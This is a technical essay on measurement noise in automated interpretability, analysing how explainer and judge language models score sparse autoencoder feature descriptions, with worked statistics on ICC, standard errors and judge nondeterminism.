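# Measurement noise in comparisons of automated interpretability methods

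## How an explanation of a feature gets its score

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in plain words, what the parts of a neural network respond to. One model, the explainer, receives texts that activate a unit of the network and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the judge (many papers call it the scorer), uses the description to predict which other texts activate the unit. The description's score is the accuracy of those predictions. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the older model GPT-2 and score the explanations. Researchers now average such scores to compare explainers, prompts, and methods of dividing a network into units. According to Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), progress on methods of dividing networks comes from small comparisons, each between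 a design and a slightly altered version of it. A small difference in average score is meaningful only if chance would rarely produce one as large.

Researchers now usually explain the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than single neurons, because most neurons are active in several unrelated kinds of context. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. A basic SAE turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds x as W₂h + b₂. Training pushes nearly all entries of h to zero. Each entry of h is a feature, and its value at a given token (a word or piece of a word) is the feature's activation there.

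### One feature through the pipeline

Most later pipelines are modeled on the open-source one that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The team ran 10 million tokens of a web corpus through a language model and its SAE, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired. A feature that never fires on this sample has no examples, so it gets no description or score. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired on that sample and about 30% fired no more than 200 times. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

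For each feature, the pipeline gives the explainer 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One feature was active on snippets such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it, roughly, as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. One random selection of example texts is called a draw, and a different draw might have led to another description. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to give narrow, concise descriptions that miss the feature's weaker uses. Choosing randomly from a broader set covers more of those uses, sometimes at the expense of the strongest. Sampling evenly across all levels of activation can lead to descriptions too vague to be useful.

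The judge then receives the description and a set of held-out snippets, the test items, some of which activate the feature. It gives a verdict on each item, and the pipeline compares these verdicts with the recorded activations to compute the feature's score. Papers usually report the mean score over many features.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the de facto standard benchmark suite for comparing SAEs, includes a version of this method. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the window counts. The explainer receives 15 windows of 21 tokens each, the 10 with the highest activations and 5 sampled with weights that favour high activations. The judge receives 14 other windows, shuffled and unmarked: 2 from the top, 2 from the weighted sample and 10 chosen at random. It returns the numbers of the windows where it expects the feature to fire. A window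 counts as active if the feature's activation anywhere in it exceeds 1% of the highest activation in the top windows. The feature's score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge classifies correctly. By default, the suite scores 1,000 randomly selected features, using up to 2 million tokens of text. The blog post that first presented *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used the small model gpt4o-mini as the judge.

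Ten of the 14 windows are random, so a judge that answered "none" for every feature would score 0.71 on plain accuracy, as long as the random windows really are inactive. Chanin ran the procedure on an SAE with random weights, tuned to fire about as often as a trained one. It averaged 0.694, against 0.790 for the trained SAE. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 0.7 to 1, and a gap of 0.03 is about a tenth of that range.

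### Four metrics

The oldest metric is simulation. From the description alone, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires at each token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s and the true activations a:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the two means. For example, the four tokens "forced to retreat yesterday" might have true activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and predictions 0, 4, 8, 0. The numerator is then 40, the two sums of squares are 48 and 44, and r = 40/√2112 = 0.87. A value of 1 means that predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. Doubling every prediction would leave r unchanged. Simulation takes a lot of computation because it needs a prediction for every token, so evaluators usually run it on a few texts that mix the strongest examples with random ones. Paulo and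 colleagues call this oversampling of strong examples a source of bias that researchers accept because it reduces variance with little computation.

Detection needs only one yes or no per test item: does this text activate the feature or not? The argument for it is that SAE features are so sparse that most of their variance lies in whether they fire at all. Suppose that 4 of 14 items are active, as in SAEBench, and that the judge says yes to 3 of those 4 and to 1 of the 10 inactive items. It is right 12 times, so plain accuracy is 12/14 = 0.86. Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight whatever their sizes:

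balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active items judged active + share of inactive items judged inactive)

Here that is ½ (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.825. The judge that always answers "none" falls to 0.5, which is also what coin-flipping earns.

Other papers give detection as an area under the curve, or AUC. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, for instance, define it as the AUC over strongly activating texts against random ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active item gets a higher rating from the judge than a randomly chosen inactive one, with a tie counted as half. When the only ratings are yes and no, this is balanced accuracy under another name. Write t for the share of active items that get a yes and f for the share of inactive items that get a yes. The active item wins outright with probability t(1 − f), and the two tie with probability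 tf + (1 − t)(1 − f). Therefore

AUC = t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = ½[t + (1 − f)]

which is the formula above. In the example there are 4 × 10 = 40 pairs; the active item wins 27 of them and ties 12, and (27 + 6)/40 is again 0.825. The two part company only if the judge gives graded ratings, for example the probability it assigns to the word "yes", an option that Paulo and colleagues mention. An AUC from bare verdicts has no finer resolution than the count of right answers behind it.

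Neither number measures how well the description would do on ordinary text. According to Paulo and colleagues, activating contexts are less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for an SAE feature. At that rate, a judge that is right on 80% of active and 80% of inactive items would give about 2,500 false alarms for every correct yes. Test sets contain a much higher share of active items than ordinary text does, because otherwise nearly every verdict would be on a text that doesn't activate the feature.

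Fuzzing applies detection to individual tokens. The pipeline marks some tokens in each text, and the judge decides whether the marks fit the description. In "were forced to retreat", the right answer is yes if "retreat" is marked and no if "were" is marked. If the judge accepts all of 4 correctly marked texts and 2 of 4 wrongly marked ones, the score is ½ (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. A description that names the right words but misses the contexts in which they activate the feature can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

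Purity reverses the roles of the judge and the activations, using the activations to predict the judge's labels. The judge labels natural texts 0, 1 or 2 according to how far they show the described concept. Van der Ben and colleagues use average precision as the score. This method ranks the texts from highest to lowest activation. At each text that shows the concept, it calculates the share of texts so far that show it, and the score is the average of those shares. With the labels reduced to present or absent, a ranking of present, present, absent, present, absent gives shares of 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average to a purity of 0.92. A feature that also fires strongly on unrelated text scores low, even if the description fits the other texts it fires on.

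Scores from different metrics are not on the same scale. For example, a score of 0.5 is well above chance for simulation but equal to chance for detection. Below, a "pipeline design" means one combination of explainer, prompt, example selection method, corpus, judge and metric.

### Where chance enters

A second run of the same design on the same SAE can differ from the first at six points:

1. The corpus sample. Other text would contain other examples and would leave other features silent.
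2. The features. An SAE may have 65,000 of them, and the evaluation scores a random few.
3. The examples that the explainer receives.
4. The explainer's output. Language models usually pick each word at random from a distribution, so the same examples can yield differently worded descriptions.
5. The test items, which may be easy or hard for a given description.
6. The judge's output. On a borderline item the same prompt can produce a yes in one call and a no in the next.

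An evaluator can hold some of these fixed. Chanin, for example, runs a variant of the SAEBench procedure on the same 1,000 features each time, so the choice of features does not add to the spread between runs. However, reusing the same features does not make them more representative of the SAE.

The samples are small because every feature requires calls to a language model. Karvonen and colleagues wanted each evaluation in their suite to finish within one to two hours per SAE, and their sample of 1,000 features is large for this kind of evaluation. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a new training penalty for SAEs in *C2R* and scored 128 features per SAE on 2 million tokens, with 15 samples for the explainer and 15 for the judge. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs shared between layers with ordinary ones on 64 features each. They used 10 million tokens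 and showed the explainer 20 snippets per feature, half of them random. They say their interpretability evaluation is limited mainly by the high cost of annotation. The SAEBench default produces 14,000 verdicts per SAE, and the evaluation by Jin and colleagues produces 1,920.

### Variance, standard error and the intraclass correlation

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. An average computed from a random sample has a spread of its own, since another sample would have given another average. The standard error is the standard deviation that the average would show over many repetitions of the sampling. For n features sampled independently, whose scores have standard deviation s, it is

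standard error = s / √n

Halving the standard error takes four times as many features. An evaluation on 64 features has about four times the standard error of one on 1,000, if the scores have the same spread in both.

This is a statement about the score of a method, that is, about a mean over features. Whether the score of a single feature can be trusted is a separate matter, and for that van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation (ICC):

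ICC = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within)]

The between-feature variance measures how much features would differ in their average scores over many repetitions. The within-feature variance measures how much a single feature's score varies between repetitions. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score in every repetition. When the ICC is near 0, a feature's score in one repetition is almost no help in predicting its score in the next. Van der Ben and colleagues adopt the convention that an ICC of 0.75 or more is good, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything lower is poor.

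The mean score can be steady even when the ICC is low, because errors that scramble the order of the features partly cancel when averaged over hundreds of features. Van der Ben and colleagues report fairly stable means alongside unstable rankings. Picking the ten clearest features of an SAE requires a high ICC, but finding out which of two prompts is better on average requires a small standard error, which is possible even with a poor ICC if the sample of features is large enough. The ICC can also be low with a careful judge if all the features are about equally easy to describe, because there is then little between-feature variance to find.

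### A running example

Later calculations use the following invented evaluation. A team scores a design by detection on 200 randomly chosen features, with 10 active and 10 inactive test items for each. Because the classes are the same size, plain accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC are equal. The mean score is 0.80. Each feature's true score is the average it would get over endless repetitions. The true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across features, which is a variance of 0.01.

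The team estimates each feature's true score from twenty verdicts, so the observed score moves in steps of 0.05. If each verdict is right with probability p, independently of the others, the observed score has variance p(1 − p)/20. Averaged over features whose p has mean 0.80 and variance 0.01, this variance is (0.80 × 0.20 − 0.01)/20 = 0.0075, which gives a standard deviation of 0.087. A feature with a true score of exactly 0.80 would score 0.70 or lower, or 0.90 or higher, in about two runs out of five.

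The ICC is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0075) = 0.57, which is moderate by the usual convention. The standard error of the mean is √(0.0175/200) = 0.0094, so the mean score in new evaluations with new features would mostly fall between 0.78 and 0.82. If the team scored the same 200 features again, only the within-feature part would vary, and the standard error would be √(0.0075/200) = 0.0061. Both standard errors are somewhat low, because the 0.0075 covers only the test items and the verdicts on them, and new examples or a newly worded description would add to it.

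Now the team changes the explainer's prompt. The true effect of this change on a feature's score varies between features, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around the mean effect, which the team wants to know. If that mean were 0.02 and the effects followed a normal distribution, the new prompt would raise the average true score but lower the true score of about one feature in three.

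## Noise from sampling features, examples and text

In the running example, the mean score varied because the team chose 200 features at random and tested each on 20 items. A real evaluation also samples the texts that the explainer reads, and takes every text from one sample of a corpus. If these samples are independent, their variances add up:

variance of the mean = (F + D + V/m) / n + C

Here n is the number of features and m the number of test items per feature. F is the variance of true scores across features. D is the variance added when a new draw of examples leads to a different description. V is the variance of a single verdict. C is the variance of any shift shared by all features in a run. Adding features shrinks everything in the brackets but doesn't change C.

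### Features and test items

In the running example F is 0.01, so the choice of features alone gives the mean a standard error of √(0.01/200) = 0.007. Test items contribute another 0.006. Raising the number of items from 20 to 200 per feature would cut the combined standard error from 0.0094 to 0.0073 but require 40,000 verdicts. Doubling the number of features instead would cut it to 0.0066 with 8,000 verdicts. Adding features usually reduces the standard error of a mean score more per verdict than adding items does.

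For a single feature, the test items matter much more: twenty verdicts leave its score with a standard error of about 0.09, and the ICC was 0.57. If the true scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.10, the twenty verdicts would contribute a variance of 0.0079, and the ICC would drop to 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.0079) = 0.17, even with the same judge, descriptions and number of items. Small samples alone can therefore produce a poor ICC. Reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take 45 items per feature in the first case and about 300 in the second.

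Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating items per feature when they compared ways of writing descriptions. In one of their tests, half of the features had detection scores between 0.67 and 0.85, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 if the scores are normally distributed. For a feature with a true score of 0.75, a score based on 200 verdicts has a standard error of 0.03. If the sampling of test items were the only source of noise, the ICC would therefore be about 0.95.

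### The examples behind the description

A new draw of examples can change a feature's description, and therefore its score, however many test items are used. Paulo and colleagues give two examples. One feature fires on words such as "buffer". From the strongest examples, the explainer described a buffer as something that separates or protects, which gave a detection accuracy of 0.74. From examples across the whole range of activation, it also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the accuracy was 0.93. Another feature responds to food, often leftovers. The strongest examples led to an accuracy of 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 0.54. The team chose these cases to illustrate the two kinds of failure, so they cannot be used to estimate D, but they show how much two descriptions of one feature can differ.

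Suppose that in the running example a feature's score varies across draws with a standard deviation of 0.05, so D = 0.0025. The standard error of the mean rises only from 0.0094 to 0.0100, but the ICC falls from 0.57 to 0.50. Even unlimited test items could not raise the ICC above 0.01/0.0125 = 0.80. To exceed that limit, the team would have to average each feature's score over several descriptions from separate draws.

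### Shifts that all features share

C is the easiest term to overlook. A corpus sample may happen to contain a lot of source code, or one random seed may pick the same positions from every feature's list of examples, and either can shift many scores together. If such shifts have a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error in the running example rises from 0.010 to 0.014. With 2,000 features it would still be slightly above 0.010. The usual formula, s/√n, does not capture these shifts, because a shift that is the same for all features does not change the spread between them.

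### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much scores move when an evaluator changes one part of the pipeline and keeps the rest. They used SAEs for two language models: Pythia-160M, a small research model, with 16,384 features, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with 65,536. Gemini Flash served as explainer and judge. Each corpus sample consisted of 10,000 texts of 32 tokens, and the explainer normally received the ten texts that activated the feature most. The team aimed for about 250 active features per condition and scored them on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. It made four kinds of change:

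- Draw: in each of five draws, the explainer received ten texts picked at random from the feature's top 100.
- Corpus: the texts came from the Pile (a mixed collection on which both SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the description.
- Paraphrase: the judge scored the original description and three rewordings of it on the same test texts.

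The table gives the ICC for each change, with Pythia before the slash and Apertus after it.

| Change | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

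By the usual convention, every ICC is poor with new texts, but most are good with new wording on the same texts. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that detection is the most stable metric and that fuzzing is unreliable under every change. From a separate variance decomposition, they conclude that pipeline choices affect scores more than SAE type does.

The paraphrase row uses the same test texts for all four wordings, which can inflate its values. If a feature happens to get easy texts, the calculation counts that luck as a stable difference between features. In the running example, a judge that always gave the same verdict on the same item would produce an ICC of 1 on a fixed set of items, even though each score would still be off by about 0.09. The paraphrase row is therefore good evidence that wording matters little for simulation and detection, but weak evidence that a feature's score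 would stay similar on a new set of test texts.

A comparison of the draw and explainer rows suggests that the test texts cause much of the noise. The ICC for detection stays at 0.75 or above when a different explainer writes a different description, but it falls sharply when the texts change as well. Similarly, three of the five draws for one Pythia feature led to the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. However, a draw in this experiment can change both the description and the texts used to test it, so the draw row mixes D and V/m. Separating them would require an additional run with fixed descriptions and new test texts.

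### How much room the scores had to differ

In the five Pythia draws, the detection scores had a mean of about 0.62 and a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.06. If all features were equally well described and the judge gave independent verdicts on ten active and ten inactive texts, the scores would still have a standard deviation of at least 0.065. The observed spread is even smaller, so the verdicts were probably not independent, since the judge answers a whole list of texts at once. With so little spread in the scores, an ICC of 0.18 corresponds to true differences between features with a standard deviation of roughly 0.02. This is a more extreme case of the calculation above with 0.04. The low ICC is a good reason for caution about detection scores based on twenty test items for these features, but it is weak evidence about detection with 200 items on features as varied as those of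 Paulo and colleagues.

Fuzzing had even less room to separate features. Its mean score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, and guessing scores 0.50. If hardly any description does better than guessing, the scores can't rank the features, however good the metric is. Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.76 with a different judge and different SAEs, so the conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable should be limited to the setup that produced it.

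Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a token-level metric, but their printed prompt asks the judge for one number per text. If they ran that prompt, each simulation score is a correlation over a handful of texts. With ten texts and a true correlation of zero, the standard error is about 1/√9 = 0.33. The simulation scores within each Pythia draw had standard deviations from 0.21 to 0.35, which is about what ten texts would produce if all features were equally easy to describe.

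The usual procedure gives the judge many more points to predict. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, describes a protocol in which the judge predicts the activation at each token of ten 64-token fragments, five strongly activating and five random, so the correlation is computed over 640 pairs of values. These pairs carry much less information than 640 independent measurements would, because neighbouring tokens are related and most activations are zero. But the task is also easier, because the judge has to find the active tokens among inactive ones. With one number per text, and all texts taken from a feature's strongest hundred, the judge would have to work out, for example, which of several passages of algebra activates the feature slightly more than the others. Few descriptions contain anything that would help with this. The simulation column of the table reports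 a text-level variant, so its near-zero values may not carry over to the standard metric.

### What a negative ICC can mean

As a ratio of variances, the true ICC can't be negative. Its estimate can be. For k repetitions of each feature's score, the simplest version is

estimated ICC = (B − W) / [B + (k − 1)W]

W is the average variance of a feature's scores around their mean, and B is k times the variance of those means across features. According to *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*, the expected value of W is the within-feature variance, and the expected value of B is the within-feature variance plus k times the between-feature variance. If there are no stable differences between features, B and W estimate the same quantity, and B will often be smaller than W by chance, making the estimate slightly negative. With five draws, the estimate can't go below −0.25.

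The negative values for simulation do not justify van der Ben and colleagues' description of the rankings as "less consistent than chance". On Pythia, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.04 and so includes zero. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports similar values, −0.12 and −0.15, for the agreement between two AI raters of medical answers, and rejects the same interpretation. Those values arose because the answers differed too little in quality for the raters' scores to show a stable order.

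There is a more specific explanation for the draws. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that the one-way formula above assumes no systematic shift between repetitions, and they call it "invalid and misleading" if there is one. Van der Ben and colleagues used this formula for the draws because they considered each draw a unique random sample. Yet their mean simulation scores for the five Pythia draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With 239 features, independent sampling would move such a mean by about 0.02. On Apertus the means were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, so the draws ranked in the same order. The order of the purity means also matched between the two models.

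Two unrelated sets of features are unlikely to agree on which draw is best unless the draws have something in common. For example, a shared random seed could have picked the same ranks from every feature's top 100. In the formula at the start of this section, C is large here.

The published means and standard deviations allow a rough correction. Assuming the same features appear in all five draws, shifts of the size seen on Pythia would push the simulation ICC to about −0.10 if features had no stable differences. The reported −0.02 is higher. Liljequist and colleagues recommend also reporting the consistency ICC, which ignores shifts that all subjects (here, features) share. For simulation, it works out at about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus; for purity, it is about 0.12 and 0.01. These values are still very poor, so scores from one draw barely help predict which features will score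 well in the next.

### When the corpus changes

A low ICC between corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in different kinds of text. For one Pythia feature, the explainer produced a description about products, services and technical processes from Pile texts, and one about disclosures and directives from Wikipedia texts. The simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. Both scores may be right if the feature has a clear role in commercial text and a vague one in encyclopedia articles. For another feature, the descriptions were about bacterial infection on the Pile and computer viruses on GitHub code, with fairly close simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79. Both descriptions seem to be parts of a broader concept of infection.

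Van der Ben and colleagues accept this point but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, since scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. This disagreement shows that there is noise, but not that the choice of corpus causes it. Moving from the Pile to C4 also replaces the explainer's examples and the test texts, and the draw row shows the effect of replacing those alone. A natural control would be a second sample of the Pile. If scores from two Pile samples disagreed as much as scores from the Pile and C4, the choice of corpus would explain none of the disagreement.

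The corpus also determines which features get a score. Of 300 candidate features on Pythia, 258 fired at least once above the team's threshold on the Pile sample, but only 215 did on Wikipedia. When the team required ten activating texts, 143 features on the Pile qualified. On Apertus, the team found 264 distinct features among 2,000 candidates, and the same requirement cut that number to 130.

The small samples explain much of this loss. Ten thousand texts of 32 tokens make 320,000 tokens, so a feature that fires 200 times in 10 million tokens would fire about six times in the sample. In the larger SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, about 30% of features fired at or below that rate, compared with about 10% in a smaller SAE for the same model. Requiring ten examples therefore shrinks n, restricts the evaluation to common features, and removes a larger share of features from a large SAE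 than from a small one. If common features are easier to describe, a comparison between the two SAEs will be biased, and sampling more features won't remove the bias.

### Lists of the best features

Many researchers use the scores to choose features, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared lists of the k highest-scoring features between conditions. Their measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists overlap a little, and the amount depends on the number of features N that compete for a place. The team therefore divides the observed overlap by the overlap expected by chance:

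chance overlap = k / (2N − k)

lift = observed overlap / chance overlap

For the top ten of 239 features, the chance overlap is 10/468 = 0.021. If the two lists share one feature, the observed overlap is 1/19 = 0.053 and the lift is 2.5. Identical lists would have a lift of 47. A lift of 2, the team's proposed pass mark, therefore means that two top-ten lists share less than one feature on average. This is a reasonable test of whether selection beats chance, but passing it does not show that the list is dependable.

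Between draws, the top-ten lift for simulation was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, and for detection it was 2.1 and 1.0. Fuzzing had the highest lift, with 6.2 and 4.5. On Pythia, this means that two lists shared two or three features out of ten. Between paraphrases, the lift for detection was about 43 on both models, which means that two lists shared around nine features.

On Pythia, detection with different explainers has an ICC of 0.75 but a top-ten lift of only 2.6, or about one shared feature. Ties probably explain much of this mismatch. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts produce scores in steps of 0.05, and the standard deviation is also about 0.05, so most of the roughly 250 features must share five or six values. Tenth place then falls among many equal scores, and the program's tie-breaking method determines which features make the list. A longer list, or one that includes all features tied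 at the cutoff, would be less arbitrary.

### Steady averages and unsteady ranks

The lists changed almost completely from draw to draw, but the mean detection score changed little, ranging from 0.611 to 0.629 on Pythia and from 0.599 to 0.604 on Apertus. A feature's detection score changes by about 0.05 between draws, enough to reorder features whose true scores differ by 0.02. Averaged over 239 features, independent changes of that size move the mean by about 0.05/√239 = 0.003.

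The movement is this small only if the changes are independent between features. Van der Ben and colleagues write that mean scores are stable across most conditions, and their data support this for detection and fuzzing. For simulation and purity, however, the means above differed greatly between draws. The simulation means also varied between corpora on Pythia, from 0.57 on code to 0.71 on the Pile.

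Scores for the same design also varied between experiments, partly for unexplained reasons. The default design used Gemini Flash as explainer, the Pile as corpus and the same type of SAE each time. On Apertus, its mean detection score was 0.694 in the corpus experiment, 0.617 in the explainer experiment, 0.703 in the paraphrase experiment and 0.700 in a comparison of SAE types. A new random choice of about 250 features could account for differences of about 0.01. The explainer experiment must have differed from the others in some further way, which changed the mean more than most of the deliberate changes did.

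### Choosing individual features

Anyone who picks features to steer a model, trace a circuit or inspect by hand relies on single scores, and the highest of these are partly the luckiest. If true scores and errors are both roughly normal, the best guess at a feature's true score is

mean + ICC × (observed score − mean)

In the running example, a feature that scores 0.95 has an expected true score of 0.80 + 0.57 × 0.15 = 0.89. If the true scores vary with a standard deviation of only 0.04, the ICC is 0.17 and the expected true score is 0.83, close to the average of 0.80. Reporting 0.95 as the quality of the chosen description overstates it in both cases.

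Scoring the shortlisted features again on new test texts, and reporting only the second score, removes the bias from selection. This takes only 2,000 verdicts for a shortlist of ten features with 200 items each. Rescoring doesn't recover good features that missed the shortlist by chance.

That requires a more reliable first round. The ICCs in the table are for a score from a single draw. If errors are independent between draws, the average of K draws has a reliability of K × ICC / [1 + (K − 1) × ICC]. Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.18, so it takes 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75. On Apertus, where the ICC is 0.07, it takes about 40. For most purposes, using more test items per draw would be more efficient, at least until the differences between descriptions become the main source of error.

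### Choosing examples by strength, at random or by stratum

The method of choosing the explainer's examples affects both the noise in the scores and their average. Always taking the ten strongest examples removes the noise from drawing examples on a fixed corpus, because every run finds the same ten. The scores then look very repeatable, but a new corpus sample will have a different top ten. Random selection gives the explainer a different mixture of strong and weak examples each time. Stratified selection fixes the mixture, for instance by taking an equal number from each tenth of the activation range.

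Stratifying the test items also reduces noise, though not by much. Suppose the judge is right on 95% of items from the stronger half of the range and 65% from the weaker half. The verdict on an item drawn at random from the whole range then has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. If the evaluator takes equal numbers from each half, the variance per item falls to the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.65 × 0.35, which is about 0.14. Paulo and colleagues stratified their activating test items, taking ten from each tenth of the range.

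On those test items, descriptions from the strongest examples had lower average detection and fuzzing scores than descriptions from random or stratified examples, which scored about the same. The descriptions from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive texts but missed more of the weakly activating ones. Paulo and colleagues point out that this disadvantage would disappear if the test used only the most strongly activating texts. The way the evaluator chooses test items thus determines which selection rule scores higher, and repeating the evaluation with new seeds but the same way of choosing items would favor the same rule each time.

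Taking the top 100 texts also samples different parts of the activation range for different features. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, the top 100 texts for a feature that fires on 2,000 of the 10,000 texts are its strongest 5%. For a feature that fires on only 40, they would include all 40 plus 60 texts on which it doesn't fire. Only 143 of the 258 active Pythia features had at least ten activating texts on the Pile, so a large share of the features can't have had a full pool of 100. Some of the instability between draws may come from explainers receiving few activating examples, or from the same few examples turning up repeatedly.

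## Noise from the model judge

So far, V, the variance of a single verdict, has included variation from both the difficulty of the test items and any changes in the judge's answer when it is asked about the same item again. A judge's answers can also depend on the wording of its instructions or the order of the items, and two judges can disagree even if each is perfectly consistent. Repeating a call averages out a judge's inconsistency with itself, but it doesn't correct for a prompt that makes the judge too lenient or a judge that misreads a certain kind of description.

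### Why temperature zero does not fix the answers

At each step, a language model scores every possible next token and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. If "yes" scores one point above "no" and all other tokens score far lower, the judge outputs "yes" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At temperature zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical scores always lead to the same answer.

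However, the scores themselves can change. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each step rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Servers process users' requests in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order of additions depends on the batch size. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a difference in the last digit can change the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly equal.

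Rounding only partly explains the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites work by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that the same batch can give the same result every time, and that users see variation because each run puts their request in a different batch. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent this. *DiFR* (2025) points out that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, the choice of subnetworks can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

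On fixed hardware, software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch can remove much of this variation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reviews research reporting that the output can still change with the number format and the number and type of processors. An evaluator who runs an open model on one machine can therefore reproduce outputs almost exactly, but a user of a commercial service usually can't control any of these conditions.

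A verdict is most likely to flip when the judge's scores for "yes" and "no" are nearly tied, because a tiny change in the scores is then enough to flip it. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, a near tie between candidate words at any earlier point can also change the text that follows. For judges that answer directly, scoring with the probability of "yes" instead of the verdict reduces the problem, since a tiny change in the scores barely changes that probability.

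### How often judges contradict themselves

Most recent measurements come from judges of chatbot answers, so they are only a rough guide to detection. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero, using one cloud platform. When the judges picked the better of two answers, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, the rate was 4.9%. On the items where Gemini's verdict changed at all, the rate was about 40%, which implies that roughly one item in eight was close to a coin flip and the rest were stable.

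*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each comparison 50 times at temperature 1, across 29 tasks. One was GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the first presentation of *SAEBench*. On average, 13.3% of its verdicts and 13.9% of the other model's differed from the majority verdict on the same question. The medians were only 4% and 6%, so a minority of questions again accounted for most of the flips. These averages probably overstate pure repeat noise on ordinary items, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and shuffled their order between trials, so the flips include any effect of order.

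Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency in this experiment but did not eliminate it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) provides a closer parallel to detection. It uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to assign replies to categories one at a time, much as a detection judge decides whether one text fits a description. When Kaplan scored 600 replies a second time, 98.5% got the same label.

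### More items or more calls

Suppose that on each call the judge is right about item i with probability pᵢ. The average of R independent verdicts on that item has the expected value pᵢ and the variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R. The items are also a random sample, so the variance of pᵢ between items comes on top. For a feature's score over m items, this gives

variance of the score = (variance between items + average within-item variance / R) / m

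With R = 1, the two parts in the brackets add up to V. More calls shrink only the second part, while more items shrink both.

Suppose a feature has a true score of 0.80, and the judge is always right on 75% of the items, always wrong on 15%, and right half the time on the remaining 10%. The mean is 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.80. The average within-item variance is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, and the variance between items is 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 − 0.80² = 0.135. Judging the same items again, however many times, removes at most 0.025 of the total variance of 0.160, or about 16%.

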